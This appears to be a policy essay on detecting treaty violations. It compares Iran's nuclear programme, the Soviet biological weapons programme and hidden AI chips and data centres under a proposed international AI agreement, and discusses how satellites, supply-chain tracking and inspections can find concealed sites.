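Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% by the time of the June 2025 strikes, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the rest from operating records. At 60%, the full stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

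The figure of ten weapons assumes that each needs 25 kg of uranium-235, the conventional "significant quantity". Iran might make fewer, because some uranium-235 would be lost in further enrichment and in making the metal parts, or more, because a skilled designer might need less than 25 kg for each. About 42 kg of the 60% material contains one significant quantity, and a single lorry could carry the whole stock.

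### How Natanz and Fordow became known

IAEA inspectors did not find either of Iran's main enrichment sites. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant near Natanz. Later that year independent analysts used satellite photographs to identify it as an enrichment plant. Construction had been going on for about two years. Iran later told the IAEA that its centrifuge work had begun in 1985, so the research had stayed hidden for about 17 years.

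When inspectors visited in February 2003, they found a nearly finished pilot plant and huge underground halls meant for some 50,000 centrifuges. The halls were still empty. Iran did not begin enriching there on a large scale until 2007, so other governments had several years to respond.

Iran could build Natanz in secret without breaking its reporting rules, because at the time it had to give the IAEA the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. It did break other rules, by failing to report imported uranium and some of its experiments. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule that required it to report a plant as soon as it decided to build one.

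Iran told the IAEA about Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom, on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had learned that Western intelligence agencies knew about the site. Four days later the American, French and British leaders announced the discovery. Iran said that it had begun building in 2007, but satellite images suggested that some work had started between 2002 and 2004. The public therefore learned about Fordow between two and seven years after work began. Western agencies had been watching the site for some of that time, but waited to collect more evidence before revealing it.

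Iran had designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to enrich roughly one bomb's worth of uranium a year. None was running when the site was exposed, and enrichment there began only in late 2011.

Foreigners discovered both plants before they could make anything. This is encouraging but weak evidence about secret plants in general, because a third plant that Iran had managed to hide would not appear in this record. Both were also large construction projects with tunnels or underground halls, and Iran planned them when it had no stock of highly enriched uranium. With such a stock, it could use a much smaller plant, perhaps in an ordinary industrial building.

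### What a breakout estimate leaves out

When officials said that Iran needed a year, or 12 days, to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, they were dividing the remaining enrichment work by the capacity of the centrifuges inspectors knew about. These estimates are useful for judging how quickly Iran could finish that work openly at Natanz or Fordow. They omit any centrifuges or uranium that inspectors do not know about, and any enrichment that a secret plant may already have done.

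The warning from a declared plant also depends on someone noticing when Iran starts enriching uranium for a bomb. Inspectors visited Iran's declared plants often, and the 2015 agreement gave them daily access to Natanz. At a secret plant, Iran could finish enriching the uranium before anyone noticed, so extra months of breakout time at Natanz would not help.

The negotiators knew this and added separate measures against a covert build-up. Inspectors were to monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts for 20 years and the uranium mines and mills for 25, so that Iran would have to hide a whole supply chain, not just one building. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. It could delay inspectors' visits to a suspicious undeclared site for up to 24 days, long enough to remove equipment, though traces of uranium are hard to clean away. The IAEA (2025) put the cost of applying the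 protocol and checking the agreement's other commitments at €10.4 million a year, which is low by military standards.

Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops. They could still count the centrifuges running at Natanz and Fordow, so breakout estimates still looked as precise as before. But inspectors no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making, and any it stored could now equip a secret plant.

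### What inspectors lost after June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several places. The same day Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on the day of the visit, and the IAEA cancelled it. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors from Iran.

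Murphy (2026) writes in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The strikes therefore reduced the rate at which Iran could openly enrich uranium. But Iran has not explained what happened to its stock of uranium enriched to 60% or let inspectors see it. The IAEA and Western governments believe most of it survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

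The IAEA also does not know where the fourth plant is, whether it works or whether it contains uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* places it in the tunnels under a mountain at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), many diplomats also believe it is there, but one senior diplomat said its location remained unknown.

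Inspectors kept part of their access for some months. By late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged declared site at least once, except a power station in early construction that held no nuclear material. They could confirm, for example, that as of late December nobody was extracting plutonium at Tehran's research reactor. At the damaged sites they had only satellite images. These showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA could not tell from the images whether the vehicles were moving the uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else.

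On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. Since then its inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. In June the IAEA could no longer confirm what was happening at the Tehran reactor. The agency also could not state the size, make-up or location of the enriched uranium stock, the number of centrifuges, or whether enrichment had stopped. Inspectors had lost access to most of the sites they could still see before the war, and the main question, about the 60% uranium, remained unresolved.

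In June, Iran and the United States agreed a memorandum that called for Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to American officials quoted in the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Dilution would have lengthened the breakout time again. By November large-scale fighting had mostly stopped but the conflict was unsettled, and Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, was refusing to send "a single atom" of the enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Iran also told the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening its nuclear sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle kept the inspectors out.

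As of December 2026, the IAEA's last figures for Iran's stock of enriched uranium are about 18 months old, though the agency aims to check such material every month. Nobody outside Iran can calculate a reliable breakout time from them, because the current size of the stock and the number of working centrifuges are unknown.

Even a full return of inspectors might not account for all of Iran's enriched uranium. If Iran handed over 400 kg and said the rest was under a collapsed tunnel, the missing tenth would contain about one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to decide whether to believe Iran, as they did when Iraq said it had destroyed weapons without witnesses. They could dig, or compare the story with samples and records, but some doubt might remain.

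### A model of the race between hiding and finding

Exiles, spies and satellites revealed the Iranian sites, and new technology may change the odds of that happening again. David Allison and Stephen Herzog's model in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* bases the chance of detection on the balance between hiding and finding. Hiding starts at 20 points and finding at 50.

They assume that AI and other commercial technologies raise the hiding score along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then levelling off at 120, because even excellent designs still require material and equipment. Detection improves in steps, by five points in year three and four points in year seven, because governments tend to invest after a crisis. In the alternative scenario, a large early investment adds 32 points over six years and makes detection more sensitive to each point of advantage.

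The model uses three speeds for the hiding technologies: doubling every three years, about every two years, or every seven months. It assumes that states attempt a secret programme once every 20 years on average. In a further version, they try up to four times as often once hiding has a clear lead. The table gives the resulting chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| Hiding technologies double every | Usual detection upgrades | Large early upgrades | Usual upgrades, more attempts | Large upgrades, more attempts |
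|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| about 2 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early spending on detection works well unless AI advances very fast, in which case governments would do better to control the enabling technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. The conclusion about very fast AI advances depends heavily on the chosen numbers. Even with the large upgrades, detection reaches only 82 points, while hiding can reach 120, so hiding is bound to overtake detection if it rises fast enough.

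The model's starting assumption, a 30-point lead for detection, is also doubtful. Under the model's formula, that lead gives a secret programme today less than one chance in 10,000 of escaping detection, so nearly all the danger comes later, after hiding has caught up. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own estimate that inspectors would miss about one undeclared enrichment programme in ten, and even harder to reconcile with Iran's 17 years of unnoticed centrifuge research.

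They base the rate of attempts partly on four secret programmes discovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. This count omits any programme that nobody found. They acknowledge that the model simplifies politics, treats attempts as independent and is meant for comparing policies, not for prediction. The model also records only whether a programme is detected, not whether it is detected in time. Timing is now the main difficulty with Iran, which enriched uranium to 60% under inspection. If it still has that material, it has only the last 1% of the enrichment work left to hide.

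## The Soviet biological weapons programme after the 1972 ban

Unlike Iraq and Iran, the Soviet Union did not have to hide its work from inspectors, because the treaty it broke, the Biological Weapons Convention, does not provide for inspections. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. By then the Soviet government was already expanding a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people and continued until at least 1992.

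### A ban without inspectors

The United States gave up biological weapons in November 1969 and then destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had also given up its own, proposed a worldwide ban. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told Congress that the British draft provided for on-site verification and banned research, and that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

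The convention lets states keep dangerous microbes in types and amounts that have a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines. Whether a laboratory is legal therefore depends largely on what its owners intend. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation.

The Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the existing biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the ban. The documents behind that decision are still secret, but Zilinskas (2016) pieced together the likely reasons from interviews with scientists and studies of Soviet military planning in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would produce new weapons and that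 the Americans would build them. Several scientists from the programme said he had no interest in weapons research and used it to gain political power and steer money to scientists he favoured. The generals thought the United States was ahead in military technology and wanted to copy whatever it developed. They also had good reason to think they could keep the programme secret.

Soviet officials, including KGB security officers who gave briefings in the secret laboratories, told their own scientists that the United States was cheating too. American intelligence had encouraged this idea until mid-1971 by using a double agent to pass on false reports of a hidden American programme. Leitenberg, who interviewed Soviet officials, concluded that these reports did not influence the decision. But with no inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it had stopped. When the Soviet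 health minister visited a former American weapons laboratory in 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

### Biopreparat

The ministries of defence, agriculture and health all ran parts of the programme. The main new part was Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the government set up in about 1973 and that secretly answered to a directorate of the military's General Staff. The cover was believable because the Soviet Union had a large civilian industry that used similar methods to make medicines and food supplements, and because Biopreparat did some real medical work. According to FAS's *Biological Weapons*, about half of Biopreparat's staff developed new weapons and the other half worked on cures and antidotes.

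The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the Soviet programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak, in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes. It also counts about 40 research and production facilities in Biopreparat alone, while Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 in the entire programme. Writers probably differ over what counts as a separate site. By any of these counts, the programme was as large as Iraq's nuclear effort, and it lasted much longer.

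The Soviet Union relied mainly on being able to make more weapons material, though it also kept some finished material in stock. At least seven or eight plants stood ready to start production if the government expected a major war. Leitenberg says that together they could have begun making thousands of tons within a year of the order.

A very high rate of production at these plants can substitute for a large secret stockpile. A state with enough spare capacity can hold almost nothing illegal until it decides to use the weapons. Monitors who search for a stockpile will then find little, and they may have only months to catch the state with one.

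### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 km east of Moscow. The exact toll is unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, as *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes.

Almost no news reached the West for six months. In October a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a vague report of a germ accident, and American intelligence heard from an émigré about deaths at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk. The CIA thought the evidence was too thin to prove a violation. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how, as fuller press reports appeared, analysts went back to the previous spring's satellite images and intercepted messages, which nobody had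 known to check for signs of an emergency. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site, Compound 19, and signs that the defence minister had visited the city.

The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (March 1980) found a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but dissented because it saw too little evidence that the site was still producing weapons.

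The Soviet government blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat, which was a reasonable explanation because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and farm animals south of Sverdlovsk had died of it. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review its evidence, and he was not convinced. An American professor who had been living in the city at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The United States had accused Soviet allies of using a poison known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and Meselson had helped show that this charge was unsupported. That false alarm probably made him slower to believe the same agencies about Sverdlovsk. After Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States in 1988, he called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax.

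Meselson changed his mind once he could investigate on site, in 1992 and 1993. By then Russia had compiled a list of 68 people who had died, to compensate their families. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, interviewed relatives and worked out where victims had been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients they could place, 60 had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Some victims lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes that began inside the strip on Monday 2 April. Weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip that day but seldom did during the rest of the month. Six villages where animals had died lay further along the line.

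Investigators could have drawn that map in the summer of 1979 if the Soviet Union had let them in, but it would not have settled whether the country had broken the treaty. Meselson estimated that the amount released was very small, so it could have come from defensive research, which the treaty permitted. American weapons experts thought the amount was far larger. People who had worked in the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter at a plant producing anthrax.

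### Defectors, visits and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. According to FAS, the programme he described was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits that followed, thought this account was decisive. He writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that both governments had collected a lot of intelligence that raised suspicions by the mid-1980s, but only Pasechnik made it credible enough to get their leaders' attention.

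Even then they moved slowly. President Bush met Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Malta five weeks after the defection and did not mention biological weapons, because the two had German reunification and much else to discuss. The American and British ambassadors did not deliver a joint protest until May 1990.

Internal Soviet papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that officials decided in December 1989 to keep blaming the Sverdlovsk outbreak on natural causes. A few weeks later the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before, and the foreign ministry backed down. Western leaders and officials raised the matter as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, by Leitenberg's count, but failed to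 get the programme closed.

Gorbachev let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Negotiations over the terms had lasted long enough for staff to clean up and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials kept the visitors out of the most suspicious rooms by claiming the rooms were under quarantine. At another, technicians admitted to smallpox research, but senior officials then contradicted them. The visits increased the experts' suspicions.

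Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, was on the Soviet side during these visits. He defected to the United States in 1992, became known as Ken Alibek, and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors. He also knew more than Pasechnik about Biopreparat as a whole.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had run the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were true, and that spring he said publicly that the KGB had admitted that the outbreak had a military cause. In September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on further visits. Experts visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994 and found signs of past weapons work, including hardened production buildings, but Kelly says they found no "smoking gun". They never got into the military laboratories, and the talks broke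 down in 1996. Zilinskas reports that under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to saying that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

### Fifteen years from violation to protest

| Event | Date | Time since the ban took effect |
|---|---|---|
| First rumours about Sverdlovsk reach American intelligence | October 1979 | 4½ years |
| American agencies report a probable weapons programme there | March 1980 | 5 years |
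| Pasechnik defects | October 1989 | 14½ years |
| Britain and the United States protest jointly | May 1990 | 15 years |
| Yeltsin admits the violation to Bush | February 1992 | 17 years |

It therefore took about five years for suspicion to become serious and about ten more for the two governments to become confident enough to confront Moscow. The five-year figure slightly overstates how long the programme avoided serious suspicion, because American intelligence was already watching Compound 19 before the accident. The ten-year delay was partly political. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of cheating throughout the 1980s, but it could not convince doubters or force an inspection, and it badly underestimated the size of the programme.

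Both breakthroughs were largely luck. If the maintenance staff at Sverdlovsk had replaced the filter, Western governments might not have had a strong clue until Pasechnik defected. If he had also stayed in Leningrad, they might not have had one until the Soviet Union broke up.

The Soviet Union let few of its citizens travel, and it restricted knowledge of the programme so tightly that even Biopreparat's managers did not know how the generals planned to use the weapons. These restrictions helped keep a secret shared by tens of thousands of people from leaking sooner. A country with a freer press and open borders would find it harder to keep so many people quiet.

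Finding the programme also did not stop it. The protests of 1990 and 1991 led to little more than a few visits, and Britain and the United States said work was still going on in September 1992. Some Biopreparat sites later turned to civilian work, but Kelly thought places such as Obolensk did so mainly because Russia had run out of money.

### Why satellites helped little

In satellite photographs, a biological weapons laboratory may look just like a vaccine laboratory. The most revealing equipment at the Russian sites, such as chambers for testing how germs spread through the air, was indoors. Even experts who walked around the sites found that all of them could serve either purpose. Satellite images were useful mainly for planning these inspections, after defectors had explained which sites mattered.

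Checking supplies would have been difficult too. UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme because the country had imported far more growth medium than its hospitals could use. A similar surplus would have been much harder to spot in the Soviet Union because its civilian industry was so large.

Microbes also reproduce, so a state can destroy its stock before inspectors arrive and grow another from a small sample. From November 1986 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, discussed a similar plan to destroy the stockpile but keep the rest of the programme. This would have removed some of the most incriminating evidence, and the reserve plants could have replaced the stockpile. The destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. An inspector who arrived after it was complete might truthfully have reported that no weapons were in storage.

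### The failed verification protocol

Members of the convention began looking for ways to check compliance soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 an expert group began work under a mandate from the United Nations conference to examine possible measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". Negotiations on a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty, ran from 1995 to 2001. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

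In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that other governments knew of its objections, but few expected it to reject the whole negotiating process as well. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch determined cheats and would put business and defence secrets at risk. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that such arrangements would "actually increase the spectre of biological warfare" by failing to confront the real problem.

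The worry about business secrets came partly from inspections by Russian experts. Under the 1992 agreement, they visited two sites belonging to Pfizer, an American drug company, which let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits probably gave away nothing valuable, but they alarmed the whole American industry and contributed to the rejection. Evans Medical, a British company, handled a similar visit comfortably with government help.

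The United States also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American research on defences against biological weapons. Diplomats said the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations to the treaty's other members (Rissanen 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*).

In December 2001, less than two hours before the scheduled end of a conference of the treaty's members, the American delegation proposed permanently disbanding the negotiating group. The conference adjourned for a year in disarray. The European Union continued to call for a legally binding agreement. Rissanen argued that America's own complaints about cheating strengthened the case for one, because inspectors could investigate such complaints and give other states legitimate grounds to act.

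The Soviet case gives some support to both sides. Visitors in 1991 and 1993–94 found no proof even though defectors had told them where to look, and Kelly doubted that any existing procedure could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. But Biopreparat's plants were too large to hide. Under a protocol, the Soviet Union would have had to declare them and let foreigners in, or omit them and risk exposure. Either choice would probably have made the work slower and riskier, even if inspectors never found a weapon.

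The United States proposed a much weaker alternative. Suspicious outbreaks would have been investigated, but the accused state would have stayed in control of the area, and disputes over compliance would have needed "mutual consent". For as long as it existed, the Soviet Union refused to let independent investigators into Sverdlovsk.

The convention still has no inspectors. Its members set up a working group in 2022 to discuss verification and other issues, but they usually decide by consensus, so a few governments can block any change. Dando and Whitby (2025), two specialists at the University of Bradford, find it hard to avoid concluding that two decades "have been wasted". They see little chance of rapid improvement and expect any effective system will eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

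### Whether the programme could have been decisive

Zilinskas suggests that Soviet generals may have hoped for a large advantage from a weapon their rivals did not know about and so could not defend against. It might have left the Soviet Union better placed to recover from a nuclear war. This is his reconstruction, since the war plans are secret. In his account, biological weapons were an addition to the nuclear arsenal, though in the late 1960s many senior officers had thought them hardly worth having alongside nuclear weapons.

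The Soviet Union also seems to have lacked a way to use biological weapons against the United States. Leitenberg says that its aircraft-based systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. FAS lists long-range missiles as a means of delivery, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. Even if it had, disease would not have destroyed American missiles and submarines, and the United States could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

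Secrecy also limited the programme's value. The Soviet Union could not openly threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, and any hint of them would have encouraged other countries to prepare defences. It kept the programme hidden for most of two decades and gained no visible political benefit from it before breaking up in December 1991.

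## Hidden AI chips and large data centres

Training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a secret AI project would resemble Iraq's uranium plant at Tarmiya more than a Soviet germ laboratory. Very few factories can make the chips, which, unlike germs, can't be grown from a small sample. But millions of chips are already in use, and a government that signed an agreement could try to hide some of them.

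MIRI's draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence is a useful test case because it sets numerical limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would find existing AI chips, move them into data centres that inspectors can monitor, and track new chips from the factory. To find undeclared chips, the coalition would use intelligence agencies, police, sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of places where monitors suspect a violation).

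The drafters expect to miss some chips. One member of the MIRI team has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay unmonitored. Researchers use this unit to compare chips of different speeds, and one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. A cheat could do far more with the top of that range, which is 50 times the bottom.

### Three monitoring tasks

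According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement has to be under someone's control. The paper divides monitoring into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones.

Watching known chips means making sure that a declared data centre does only permitted work. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. Some of these methods might expose commercial or military secrets, and engineers are still developing ways to prevent this. As a crude fallback, inspectors who cannot tell what a data centre is doing can have its power cut and check that it stays off.

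Tracking new chips means following each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored building. Finding hidden chips requires a separate search for any that nobody declared when the agreement began or that went missing later.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals concentrate on watching known chips. The IAEA similarly concentrated on known facilities in Iraq before 1991. Of the three monitoring tasks, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing. They do not conclude that most research should go into this search, because progress on the other two may be easier.

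### Why new chips are easier to track than old ones

The supply chain for AI chips depends on unusually few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the fast memory that AI chips need. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only builder of the machines that print the finest patterns on the silicon. Inspectors at a fairly small number of sites could therefore count most of the world's new AI chips as they were made. The inspectors would also have to work in Chinese factories, because China has its own growing chip industry.

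If the counting failed, the parties could stop chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Even if smaller factories became good enough to make such chips, they would still be easier to spot than the data centres their chips went into.

None of this helps much with chips that companies have already sold. A camera in a Taiwanese factory cannot show where a chip shipped in 2024 is now. The chip may have passed through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a cloud company in three countries, and the last owner may have resold it. Factory records still give the total number made, so monitors would at least know roughly how many chips they were looking for.

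If monitors can track new chips, nobody can add to a hidden stock after the agreement begins, so monitors need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. But this gives governments a strong reason to hide chips before they sign.

### How many chips are already hard to find

The research group Epoch AI has used company reports, permits and satellite photographs to work out who owns the world's AI chips and where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% to a particular site.

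The 15% is a poor guide to what governments could achieve, because Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large facilities. The 78% may be too optimistic, since a company known to own 100,000 chips could keep 5,000 of them in an undisclosed building. Coverage of China is especially thin. In early 2025, another Epoch AI dataset covered only about 2% of the chips Nvidia had designed for sale there.

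Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would identify most of these owners and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, though a cluster that large would require one owner to have collected nearly all the missing chips.

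Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can move without permission. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

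Epoch AI reached these figures in two ways. First, it added up the cases in indictments and press reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The similarity of the two results is reassuring, but both ranges were wide, and the two methods may rely partly on reports about the same chips. The first method also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a share between 10% and 80%, with 25% as the middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

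Two cases make up most of the documented total. In one, American prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia listed equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. UN inspectors made a similar subtraction for Iraq's growth medium, but the gap is weaker evidence here because nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 chips reached China, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations on Epoch AI's list.

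Chip smugglers' methods seem simple. Chinese dealers told reporters they used foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS (2025), an American think tank. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. In September, C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, reported that the chips were still getting through, some via universities and Southeast Asian middlemen.

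Selling the chips is legal inside China, so the police there have had no reason to stop it. If China promised under an agreement to declare every chip, the open market would presumably shrink. But a government hiding chips for itself would control its own customs officers. It would also have no need to advertise, and journalists found many of the current dealers because those dealers were looking for customers.

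Detection can also come late. Epoch AI assumes a fairly high detection rate because catching a regular smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments. That helps with counting smuggled chips, but by then the chips have arrived and may have been running for months.

### What monitors can see at each size

A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs roughly 100 to 200 megawatts (MW), about what Tarmiya's substation could supply. It also needs cooling equipment on a similar scale, which satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site this large would be difficult for a government, though they do not rule it out.

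The computers in a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. But they would give off 10 MW of heat, and the operator would probably remove it with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which look odd beside such a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

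At 1,000 H100-equivalents this clue largely disappears, because the operator can use air-cooled machines like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and 43% of American commercial buildings have the same kind of units.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample. It missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW, though four is a small sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip boundary is based on this one public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

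Electricity records are also more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. Data centres draw a large, steady load day and night, while most offices use much less after dark. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, though this count probably omits some, especially in China. Monitors could check a list of that length, even after adding the smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines that also run around the clock. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW would add millions of ordinary businesses to the list.

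Human sources can reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. Builders apply for permits, suppliers keep invoices, and employees know roughly what they are working on. These clues depend less on the size of the cooling plant, but there are fewer of them at smaller sites, which have fewer workers and suppliers.

All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. An operator that generates its own electricity leaves no record with the power company, and its cooling equipment would attract little attention inside a large factory. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with such concealment, monitors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. So a government that took these precautions might hide about ten times as many chips in one place as a company that did not.

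Other sensors would help mainly after monitors already suspected a particular site. Instruments in the ground can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even at an underground site, but only from nearby. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to enter the country's airspace. A training cluster's heaviest network traffic stays inside the building, so eavesdroppers outside cannot pick it up. Satellites remain the main way to search a country that does not cooperate. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that intelligence agencies develop more ways to monitor AI computing without a rival's help.

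### Underwater data centres

Some researchers have suggested that a government might hide a data centre on the seabed, where optical satellites cannot see it and cold water would cool the chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether this would work for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Small underwater data centres already exist. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese company, Highlander, runs a commercial site off Hainan. A cluster as large as the one in the study would need 75 to 100 larger capsules spread over 2 to 9 hectares of seabed. Existing undersea cables can carry more than enough power for them.

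Once the cluster was running, monitors would have trouble finding it. The study estimates that in most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat enough that the surface warmed by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. The warming would be easier to detect in calm, shallow water. The electrical transformers would hum, but a listening buoy would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to detect them, which usually means inside the country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also make a similar noise.

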